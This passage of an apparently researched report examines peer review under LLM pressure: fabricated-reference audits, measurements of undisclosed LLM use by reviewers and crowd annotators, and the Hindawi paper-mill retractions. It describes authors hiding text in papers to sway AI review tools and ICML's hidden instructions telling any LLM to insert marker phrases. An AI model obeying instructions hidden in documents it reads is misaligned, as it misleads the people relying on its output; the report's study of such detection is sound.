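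This trial tested longer reviews, so it does not show that reviewers favour long papers. It does weaken evidence based on ratings of reviews, including the high ratings of the newcomers at ICML 2020, whose reviews were unusually long. Authors' ratings are also biased towards favourable reviews. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their own paper 1.4 points lower than those recommending acceptance, after allowing for length and quality. A conference that rewards its highest-rated reviewers may therefore encourage long, favourable reviews.

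### Fabricated references

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, or gives false details for one that does. LLMs often produce them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes one with a real title and the correct venue, but with every author wrong. These errors are useful evidence about peer review because anyone can check later whether the cited work exists. It is much harder to show afterward that a reviewer should have noticed a flawed method.

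GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its staff checked the references that the software flagged. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), they confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. The NeurIPS board told Fortune that reviewers had been instructed to flag fabricated references (Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board added that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since authors may have asked an LLM to format a real one.

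GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors, but academics have found even higher rates. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three NLP conferences and their workshops. They found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). The most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, had the highest rate, 3.7%. These are minimum figures because the researchers mainly checked references to NLP conference papers and arXiv preprints.

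The rates are lower in other sciences but also rising. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and about 57 in early 2026, according to NDTV's *Thousands Of Medical Papers Found Citing Studies That Never Existed*. In physics, chemistry, engineering and computing, the team found them in one paper in 1,600 in 2023 and one in 435 in early 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Publishers had retracted two of the 619 affected papers by the time of the audit.

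The increase in fabricated references is better established than their total number, for which estimates vary widely. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 over about three years, whereas *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates 146,932 in 2025 alone, in a different collection that includes three preprint archives.

Some reviewers do check references. The program chairs of ACL 2026 write that reviewers identified many fabricated references, which led to desk rejections. A final check then found more in over 100 accepted papers, which ACL also rejected. Business News This Week reports that fabricated references were less than half as common in peer-reviewed medical articles (16.4 per 10,000) as in medRxiv preprints (37.2 per 10,000). Journals may have removed some of them, but careful authors may also be more likely to get published. Audits of published papers count only the errors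 that reviewers missed, so they cannot measure the share that reviewers catch.

Reviewers have little incentive to check every reference. Papers at EMNLP 2025 had a median of 39 references. At a minute each, checking them would take about 39 minutes, or a third of the time that reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent on a whole manuscript. If 3.7% of papers contain a fabricated reference, a reviewer would have to spend more than 17 hours checking about 27 papers to find one such paper.

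Software greatly reduces this work but still leaves some for people. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspect reference, but manual checks confirmed a fabrication in only 295 of them. Most of the others were flagged because of errors in reading or matching the references. The table shows what the team would have found by checking only the papers with several suspect references.

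| Suspect references in the paper | Papers to check by hand | Affected papers found | Share of the 295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 77 | 59 | 20% |
| Three or more | 168 | 96 | 33% |
| Two or more | 694 | 172 | 58% |
| One or more | 2,950 | 295 | 100% |

Checking only the papers with four or more suspect references takes little work but misses 80% of the affected papers. The 2,256 papers with a single suspect reference include another 123 affected ones, but finding each one requires checking about 18 papers.

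ICLR screened all its 2026 submissions in a similar way. Its software compared references with bibliographic databases and web searches, and also produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then program chairs checked the flagged references, so at least three people examined every flagged paper. The conference desk-rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal. ICLR doesn't say how many papers its software flagged. If the share was the same as in Sakai and colleagues' study, the software would have flagged about 3,200 of the 19,525 submissions, which would have required at least 9,700 human checks.

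Checking references is also one of the easiest parts of a review to automate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that, in their experience, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than several weeks. A conference could remove every fabricated reference and still accept papers with broken proofs or badly designed experiments.

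### How a shortcut stops working

Suppose an editor receives 100 careful papers and 100 careless ones. Good writing takes effort, so 80 of the careful papers are well written but only 30 of the careless ones are. If the editor sends only well-written papers to reviewers, 73% of those papers will be careful. Then a new tool makes good writing easier, and 95 careful papers and 90 careless ones are well written. Under the same rule, the editor now sends reviewers 185 papers instead of 110, and only 51% of them are careful.

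No author in this example needs to be trying to deceive anyone. Careful and careless authors both use the tool to explain their work more clearly. It improves both groups' writing, so good writing no longer helps the editor tell careful papers from careless ones.

The same thing can happen in AI training. Goldberg and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs used to judge other models' answers prefer longer ones, and that training on these judgments can make models write longer answers. *MMReview* (2025) reports that LLMs also tend to give longer papers higher scores when reviewing them, which does not match human reviewers' judgments well. If conferences used such scores, authors would have a reason to write longer papers, though that remains a prediction.

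Reference checks could lose some of their value in a similar way. A fabricated reference now suggests that authors did not check their own paper. If every conference screens for fabricated references, authors can run the same software before submitting and correct whatever it finds. Readers would benefit from more accurate references, but fabricated ones would no longer help identify careless papers.

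### Polished prose

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues provide the best measurement of a reviewers' shortcut that is failing. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover much of the natural and social sciences. To detect LLM use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in human-written abstracts from before 2023 and in LLM rewrites of those abstracts. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first paper that showed signs of LLM use, and compared the author's output with that of similar authors who showed none.

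After adopting LLMs, authors posted an estimated 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than they otherwise would have.

Kusumegi and colleagues also measured how complex the writing was by the length of its sentences and words. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

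Complex LLM-assisted papers did worse in peer review, the source of both measures of quality, so these results don't show that polished prose fools reviewers. If complex writing had misled them, these papers should have done better. Reviewers may have recognised weak research behind the prose or simply disliked text that sounded like an LLM. In either case, complex writing is no longer a reliable sign that a paper will do well in review. Reviewers who used it to decide which papers deserved close attention now have to read more of each paper, while authors are producing more papers.

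The study also cannot establish that LLMs caused the increase in output, because authors may start using LLMs when they are already becoming more productive. The detector relies on abstracts and probably misses authors who heavily edit an LLM's text. The data end in mid-2024, and the effects may be larger with more capable LLMs.

Some of the change is an improvement. The increase in output was largest among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, reaching 89% on bioRxiv, while researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%, depending on the archive. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, found a similar pattern in 21 million abstracts, where vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure simpler in 2024, especially among authors working in non-native English contexts. Rogers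 and Augenstein had complained that reviewers treated language errors as a sign of sloppy research. An LLM that corrects English makes review fairer for authors who were judged that way.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on prose may turn to authors' reputations and institutions instead. That would reduce the benefit for researchers at less famous universities. This shift is less likely at conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers.

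### Extra experiments and citations

Authors can also anticipate objections. If reviewers routinely ask for another experiment, authors have a reason to include one even when it does not test the main claim. Rogers and Augenstein argue that reviewers' preference for record-breaking results encourages researchers to compete by using ever more data and computing power. Their argument is plausible, but they present no measurements, and none of the studies of stock objections shows that authors changed their papers in response.

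Even if authors respond this way, the result is not always bad. An extra experiment makes the paper more convincing if it could have disproved the main claim, but it just takes up authors' and reviewers' time if the authors added it only because reviewers expect a longer results section. A reviewer short of time may find it hard to tell the two kinds of experiment apart.

Surveys provide better evidence that authors are willing to add citations strategically. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Fong and Wilhite in which over 40% of authors across several disciplines said they would add non-essential citations before submitting to a journal known to ask for them. In another survey they cite, 22.7% of 220 researchers at an American health institute reported receiving reviews that asked for unnecessary references to the reviewer's own papers. Authors usually don't know who their reviewers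 are, so some may have been wrong about whose papers they were asked to cite. Both surveys concern demands from journals or reviewers, so neither shows how often authors add citations to flatter a reviewer who has not asked. The extra citations in the papers at ICML and EC may all have been legitimate.

### Influencing reviewers directly

Some authors try to influence the reviewer instead of changing how the paper looks. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs were concerned about fake reviewer accounts as well as collusion through bidding. Organised fraud can go much further, but even ordinary authors may behave differently once they know who their reviewers are.

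During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a weakness in the OpenReview website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before authors replied, froze the discussions and gave each paper a new area chair. It also banned community members it found responsible and rejected their submissions, although many of the cases came from people outside the community.

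ICLR does not say how many attempts it confirmed or whether similar ones had occurred before the leak. Still, the timing suggests that anonymity normally prevents some of this behaviour. The response also took a great deal of expert time, since the new area chairs had to infer what the reviewers would probably have concluded from unfinished discussions.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors have also tried to influence AI tools that reviewers might use, by hiding text in their papers that only such tools would be likely to read. This can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to an AI system, so these authors presumably expected that some reviewers would.

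## Audits of undisclosed AI use by reviewers and annotators

Hidden instructions to AI tools can only work if reviewers give papers to an LLM. Many reviewers use LLMs, but estimates of how many range from 1.5% to about half at a single conference, because researchers have measured different things. Some estimate the share of machine-written text across thousands of reviews, and others run a detector on each review. The organisers of ICML 2026 put a hidden marker in the papers.

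### Estimates for a whole set of reviews

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated the share of machine-written sentences in reviews from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, without identifying which reviews were machine-written. They compared how often adjectives appeared in old human reviews, in reviews they had ChatGPT write, and in the new reviews. Suppose that "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 2% of sentences in a new set of reviews, about 11% of all sentences in that set are probably machine-written. They combined the evidence from all non-technical adjectives and chose the share that best fitted the data.

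"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that an LLM had written or substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. It found no significant increase in such sentences in reviews for 15 Nature-family journals after ChatGPT's release. The method's estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points on test sets where the true share was known.

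These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They are shares of sentences, not of reviewers, so 10% could mean that a tenth of reviewers delegated the whole report or that every reviewer delegated a tenth of it. Using ChatGPT to correct grammar hardly changed the estimate, but using it to expand a reviewer's bullet points could account for much of the increase. Liang and colleagues did not believe that many reviewers were generating entire reviews with AI.

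### Detectors applied to single reviews

Two years later, Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, classified every review for ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Pangram benefits commercially from a high figure, but it published its results and ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. The detector labelled none as fully AI-generated and only about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI.

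Detectors are less reliable when a reviewer writes a report and asks an LLM to polish it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 50,156 reviews with known degrees of AI involvement, starting from human reviews written in 2017 or earlier. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the unpolished human reviews, though it may have been trained on them. But it labelled 3.1% of the polished human reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The best open-source detector missed about 30% of the fully generated reviews.

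Saha and colleagues therefore think the 21% estimate for ICLR may be too high. Even if reviewers had written all the other reviews themselves and polished them with an LLM, an error rate of 3.1% would lower the estimate only to about 19%. Reviews that an LLM expanded from a reviewer's own notes could be a larger source of error, because detectors can mistake them for fully generated reviews. Nobody knows how many ICLR reviewers worked this way. ICLR also allowed some LLM use if reviewers disclosed it, and Emi does not report how many did.

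An error rate that barely affects an overall estimate can still be too high for punishing individuals. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so wrongly flagging 3% of them would mean about 2,250 false accusations. ICLR used detectors only to select reviews for closer inspection. It required an area chair to find concrete evidence of a poor review, such as false claims or invented references, before it punished anyone. This protects honest reviewers, but someone who submitted a plausible LLM-written report without reading the paper would probably escape punishment.

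### The hidden marker at ICML 2026

ICML had two policies for reviewers. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a report, but not to judge the paper. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. The organisers then added hidden instructions to each paper for any LLM reading it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its answer. A reviewer who gave the paper to an LLM and pasted the answer into a report would usually paste the phrases too.

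Agarwal and colleagues found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers. ICML first linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers, but later corrected the number to 398. The other 108 were not serving as the reciprocal reviewer for any active submission. Fifty-one reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool.

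The marker protects against false accusations much better than a detector does. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that reviewers' style changes over time, partly because they read LLM-written text. Past reviews are therefore an unreliable standard for judging new ones. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one human review in 1,000 would produce about 53 false accusations among the roughly 53,000 ICML reviews written under the ban.

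The organisers choose the marker's phrases at random, so a reviewer's style has little effect on the chance of a match. The phrases came from a list of 170,000, and the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the 53,000 reviews at one in 10,000. They also had someone read every flagged review, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

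The 795 reviews are a minimum because LLMs sometimes ignored the hidden text, reviewers could edit the LLM's output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. A reviewer who asked an LLM for its opinion of a paper and then wrote the report unaided would not be detected. Agarwal and colleagues say the marker may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses".

### Three measurements at one conference

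*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the marker used at ICML with an anonymous survey of reviewers, conducted in July 2026 after the review process had ended, and with the results of running Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews. The last row of the table covers reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and whom the organisers assigned to one at random.

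| | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the marker | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classified as AI-generated or mixed | 52% | 65% |

The right-hand column shows that the marker missed much of the prohibited LLM use. The permissive policy also prohibited using an LLM to draft an outline or parts of a review, yet 16.2% of surveyed reviewers under that policy admitted doing so. The marker appeared in only 2.9% of reviews.

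The survey probably understates violations of the ban. It excluded everyone the marker had caught, only about 7% of reviewers answered, and winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented. Some people may also have been unwilling to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously. But Pangram's 52% may include reviews that complied with the ban, because its "mixed" category doesn't show what the LLM did, and the ban allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. The true violation rate was probably above 22.5% and may have been close to half.

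Kim and colleagues also tested whether the policy affected reviewers' judgments. Among 940 papers with reviews from both randomly assigned groups, the average difference in scores was 0.002 points on a six-point scale. In a separate comparison, the conference accepted 27.0% of papers it had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of similar papers under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5% to 8% longer.

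In these results, the choice of policy made little difference, but LLM use may still have mattered, because many reviewers ignored the ban. By Pangram's classification, the permissive policy raised AI involvement by only 13 percentage points. With a difference that small and a margin of error of about 0.07 points for scores, using an LLM could have changed a reviewer's score by about half a point in either direction. If the survey's difference of 69 percentage points is closer to the truth, the largest effect consistent with the data is about 0.1 points.

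### AI text at *Organization Science*

Machine learning researchers may use LLMs more readily than other reviewers, so evidence from another field is useful. The editors of the management journal *Organization Science* studied its records from January 2021 to February 2026. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's detector on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions and the text of 10,389 reviews, which were the 79% that reviewers had typed into the submission system instead of uploading as a PDF. Pangram supplied research credits and technical support. The detector correctly classified nearly all submissions from before ChatGPT as human-written.

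The editorial reports that submissions have risen by 42% since late 2022. That figure compares January 2024 through November 2025 with January 2022 through November 2023, so the earlier period includes a year in which authors could use ChatGPT. By February 2026, most abstracts showed some AI writing. Submissions with little or none had declined, and Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth to AI. But some authors would have submitted the same papers anyway and only used an LLM to write them, so the counts do not measure how many additional papers AI produced.

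Before peer review, editors rejected 70% of papers whose abstracts scored above 70% for AI writing, compared with 44% of those that scored below 15%. Among papers by the same authors, however, AI writing no longer predicted rejection. This suggests that authors who generally write weaker papers also rely more on LLMs.

More than 30% of recent reviews contained some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reports on the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI text emphasized theory more and data less. These reviews were about as long as others but much harder to read, with an estimated readability gap of more than two standard deviations between a fully AI-written report and a fully human one. These measures rely on sentence length, word length and counts of words such as "mechanism" and "sample", so they do not show which reviewers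 found more errors.

The mostly AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics. Liang and colleagues had found a similar pattern at conferences, where the reviews that most resembled others of the same paper contained more AI text. Editors ask for several reports partly to get independent opinions. If two reviewers rely on similar LLMs, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

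The editorial found no sign that AI-heavy reviews made rejection more or less likely, and suggests that editors ignored them and relied on other reviewers or their own judgment. The evidence for this is weak because the estimate is imprecise. Replacing entirely human reviews with entirely AI-written ones could have lowered the rejection rate by 8 percentage points or raised it by 17. Compensating for poor reviews would also take up editors' time. As submissions grew, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

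### Paid annotators

AI developers who pay people for their judgments face the same problem. Crowd workers are paid for each small online task they complete, so they earn more per hour if an LLM does the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise abstracts. They recorded the workers' keystrokes, ran a detector for LLM-written text on the summaries, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used an LLM.

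A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated LLM use at about 30% when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. The LLM-assisted answers were of high quality but unusually alike. A developer who checked only the quality of individual answers would therefore have had no reason to suspect LLM use.

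Both studies date from 2023 and concern a writing task that LLMs do well, so they can't show how often specialists delegate to LLMs when developers hire them to judge a proof or a laboratory protocol. Specialists may take more pride in their work, but they too can save time by asking an LLM. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and over half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

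Delegation to an LLM may also be harder to detect in the ratings that developers use for training. An annotator who chooses the better of two answers may write nothing, so a text detector has nothing to examine. If the annotator asked an LLM which answer is better, the developer trains on the LLM's opinion despite having paid for a human one.

### Assistance and substitution

Whether AI text in a review is a problem depends on who judged the paper as well as who wrote the review. A reviewer may reach every conclusion alone and use an LLM only to help with the English, or may restate an LLM's verdict in their own words.

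| | Reviewer writes the report | LLM writes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges the paper | Ordinary review | Assistance, which a detector may flag |
| LLM judges the paper | Substitution, which a detector will probably miss | Substitution, which a detector will probably flag |

Detectors and markers can thus overstate how much AI substitutes for reviewers in some cases and understate it in others. In the ICML survey, the most common uses were forms of assistance. Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 74% used them to polish their own text, 67% to help understand the paper and 38% to review related work. But 41% of those under the permissive policy used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention, and 15% used one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited.

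Among reviewers who used an LLM, about 84% said they checked its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. These figures are self-reported, and a few respondents acknowledged that an LLM had influenced their final judgment.

Reviews at ICLR with more AI text gave higher scores, and Emi argues from this that reviewers were delegating judgment to LLMs. If LLMs had only rewritten reviewers' opinions, he reasons, the average scores should have been the same. But the reviewers who used LLMs may have been more lenient anyway or received better papers. The ICML trial avoided both problems through random assignment and found no difference in scores, though it could have missed a moderate one.

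### Overload and other reasons for delegating

Overload is one plausible reason reviewers delegate work to AI. ICML's main track had 90,822 reviews from 17,310 reviewers, or about 5.2 each, compared with 4.2 at ICLR. Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate LLM use to Kim and colleagues often mentioned excessive workload and time pressure. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, but some of those reviewers may have had enough time and started late.

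Other evidence suggests that people delegate to AI even when they aren't overloaded. At *Organization Science*, the load per reviewer stayed about the same while AI text in reviews increased, though other journals may have been sending the same reviewers more requests. Crowd workers can choose how many tasks to accept, but they have a financial reason to delegate even when they accept only a few.

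Reviewers who want help with English or find LLMs convenient would probably still use them if they had fewer papers to review. In the ICML survey, 76% of LLM users said that using one had reduced the time they spent, while 12.5% said it had increased it. Many were also unsure which uses the rules allowed, and clearer instructions could fix that without any change in workload.

Low accountability may contribute too. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews by people who replied less often to authors. These reviewers may have cared less about the task or had too many papers to discuss. AI text was also more common among reviewers who reported low confidence. Some of them may have turned to an LLM because they didn't understand the paper. If so, matching papers to reviewers better would help more than a lighter load.

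None of these studies assigned workloads at random, so they cannot separate overload from the other causes. The survey answers make it likely that overload increases delegation. But if much of the delegation is for convenience, recruiting more reviewers would reduce each person's load without restoring much of the human judgment that a conference expects.

### The case against bans

Critics argue that bans on AI use punish a symptom. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls ICML's enforcement absurd because it left the review process itself unchanged. The post argues that large conferences have made reviewing a bureaucratic routine, which people naturally hand to machines, and that further rules make the work more mechanical and so better suited to an LLM. It also mocks the evidence behind ICML's two policies, which included a survey that only 74 of 500 reviewers answered.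 It predicts that reviewers will check for hidden markers next time.

Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* similarly argues that authors are submitting more AI-assisted papers because universities reward the number of publications, a practice much older than LLMs. To test this, the editors compared business schools that had published similar amounts before an influential journal ranking appeared in 2005. Schools that responded to the ranking by publishing more in the listed journals also increased their AI-assisted submissions more after ChatGPT's release. The editors acknowledge that a school's response to the ranking is a noisy measure of its incentives. If they are right, detecting AI text would not remove the pressure to submit more papers, and reviewers would remain overloaded.

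Still, bans do reduce LLM use. Among reviewers whom ICML's organisers randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. Of the reviewers who did not use an LLM and explained why, 62% mentioned the rules. Simple requests and obstacles also reduced LLM use among crowd workers. A ban may therefore be worth having even if it does nothing about the reasons people turn to LLMs.

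People who follow the rule give up a tool that might save them time, while most of those who break it go unpunished. Some ICML respondents therefore wanted to allow broad use. Others preferred a complete ban because they expected reviewers to stretch any exception. Enforcement also reduces reviewing capacity. If a review takes three hours, as Leike assumed, replacing all 795 deleted reviews would take other experts almost 2,400 hours, though ICML did not need to replace reviews of papers it had rejected.

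Many respondents suggested judging reviewers on the quality of their reports, whatever tools they used. This would avoid the need to detect AI use, but at conferences the judging falls mainly to area chairs, who are already harder to recruit than reviewers. Of the 160 area chairs in the ICML survey, 47% had themselves used an LLM for their duties, and nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to synthesise the reviewers' opinions.

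## Investigations of paper mills and special issues

Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent papers or sell authorship of them, and they have often arranged who reviews those papers as well. Hindawi has had to retract more papers because of this than any other publisher. (A retraction is a public notice that readers should not rely on a paper.) The Hindawi case is strong evidence that failures of checking are discovered late and in large numbers, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of reviewers causes them.

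### The Hindawi case

Hindawi published more than 200 open-access journals, which are free to read because authors pay a fee for each published paper. According to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*, Hindawi attracted authors with persistent emails, quick publication and special issues, which are themed collections often run by guest editors. The American publisher Wiley bought Hindawi in January 2021 for $298 million.

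The journal *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* went from publishing about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in part of 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022). Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher whose investigations had led to hundreds of retractions, argued that publishers should treat such growth as a sign of possible fraud.

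Hindawi began investigating in April 2022, after a journal's chief editor raised concerns about papers in one special issue. Its research integrity staff found the same suspicious reviewers and editors at other journals. In September, Hindawi announced it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals, as described in Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). The evidence came mainly from peer review records, which showed that different reviews contained the same text, a few people had reviewed a great many papers, and some reviews had arrived extremely quickly.

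*Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security*, by Wiley's research head (Flynn, 2023), gives the company's account of how this happened. Impostors with invented credentials became guest editors. Journals give guest editors some freedom to commission papers and recruit authors, and the impostors used it to publish fraudulent work. In another case, a professor ran two special issues from a former student's email account. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* reports that they contained nearly 300 articles, which the psychologist Dorothy Bishop called "mostly meaningless gobbledegook".

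Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi's special issues in mid-October 2022, six months after the chief editor's warning, and resumed in mid-January 2023. Clarivate then removed 19 Hindawi journals from its Web of Science index for failing to meet its criteria.

The number of retractions turned out to be far larger than Wiley had expected.

| Date | Hindawi retractions |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 511 announced |
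| April 2023 | About 1,200 more in progress |
| December 2023 | Over 8,000 since January |
| February 2026 | 11,486 in total |

*Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (Retraction Watch, 2023) gives the December figure, and *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) gives the total. Subtracting the first from the second leaves fewer than 3,500 retractions for all other years.

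In its standard retraction notice, quoted in Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), Hindawi calls the article unreliable but adds that it has not investigated whether the authors knew of the manipulation. Some of the 11,486 papers may therefore be genuine work submitted to a corrupt special issue.

There may also be fraudulent papers that Hindawi has not retracted. The polemical blog For Better Science (2023) claims that independent investigators had linked almost 6,000 Hindawi papers from 2021 and 2022 to paper mills. It acknowledges that many of the first 511 papers Hindawi retracted had no critical comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. Outsiders could read the articles but not the confidential reviews, while Hindawi could see who had reviewed each paper, so each probably found papers that the other had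 missed.

Wiley's chief executive told investors in June 2023 that the disruption had reduced expected revenue by $30 million in the financial year just ended (*Q4 2023 John Wiley & Sons Inc. Earnings Call*, 2023). He expected Wiley to lose another $30 million to $35 million the following year, but called it "a year of revitalization for Hindawi". By December, Wiley had raised the second estimate to between $35 million and $40 million and decided to drop the Hindawi name. The lost revenue for the two years adds up to at least $65 million, more than a fifth of the purchase price. Hindawi (2024) announced that its journals would join Wiley's portfolio of nearly 2,000.

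### Who gained from publication

Fraud on this scale was possible because nearly everyone involved gained when a paper was published. Some researchers need publications to qualify or win promotion, and a mill can sell them a finished paper or a place on its author list. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted buying or selling papers, writing papers for others, or letting others write theirs.

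Mills also pay editors. A *Science* investigation, summarised by a library blog at George Washington University, found that over 50 editors had agreed to take part and that some payments reached $20,000.

An open-access publisher earns its fee only if it publishes the paper, so it loses income when a careful editor rejects one. At an assumed fee of $2,000, the two special issues run from the student's email account would have brought in almost $600,000. Fraud can eventually cost the publisher far more than it earns in fees, as Wiley discovered, but only after the fraud is exposed.

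Guest editors could also choose the reviewers, which removed the main protection against a dishonest editor. A fraudulent paper has to get past every honest, independent reviewer, but adding more reviewers makes no difference if a corrupt editor selects them all. Hindawi ran more than 70 automated checks on manuscripts, but these could not make up for reviewers and editors who were working together. Flintoft (2024) said in a presentation for Wiley that publishers had traditionally relied on trust and made only "minimal identity checks" on authors, reviewers and editors.

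Copied reports reduced the work involved, since a reviewer who has already agreed to approve a paper doesn't need to read it and can reuse a report written for another paper. *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025), by two editors of *PLOS Medicine*, lists "review mills" alongside paper mills as a form of organised manipulation.

It is hard to say how common copied reports are, because most journals keep reviews confidential. Repeated text does not prove fraud, since an honest reviewer may reuse a paragraph about statistics or data sharing. Hindawi had stronger grounds for suspicion because it found repeated text together with unusual speed and the same small groups of people. LLMs can word every report differently, so repeated text is likely to become a less useful warning sign.

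### The delay before retraction

Oppenlaender measured how long ten publishers took to retract papers after publishing them. The table shows six of the ten. The rates cover everything each publisher has issued since 1997, and the delays are medians.

| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320 | 480 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 284 | 651 |
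| PLOS | 1,080 | 27 | 1,568 |
| Wiley, without Hindawi | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 |

The figure for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) comes almost entirely from one batch of 347 papers, which ACM retracted from two conference proceedings between July and September 2021 because of compromised peer review. The median of 189 days means that a typical paper in this batch had appeared between late December 2020 and late March 2021, so readers could have relied on it for about six months.

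The median delay between publication and retraction at Hindawi was about 16 months. A paper retracted on August 1, 2023, after that delay would have appeared in early April 2022, around the time the chief editor raised the first concerns, so nearly all of its delay came after the first internal warning. Some of that time was spent establishing which papers were affected and giving authors a chance to respond.

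The delays at ACM and Hindawi are shorter than those at PLOS, where a typical retraction came more than four years after publication. One investigation can cover hundreds of papers, and a publisher that has just expanded rapidly will have many recent ones to retract. These medians also exclude fraudulent papers that have not been retracted. Richardson and colleagues found 2,213 articles linked by duplicated images, which suggests that the studies did not take place as described, but publishers had retracted only 34.1% of them.

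Mass retractions have continued since Hindawi. Sage retracted more than 450 papers in August 2024 from a journal it had acquired with IOS Press, and later retracted 678 more, citing reviewers it could not verify. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* puts the journal's total at over 1,500, so the journal probably accounts for about nine in ten of IOS Press's retractions in the table.

### Fraud concentrated among a few editors

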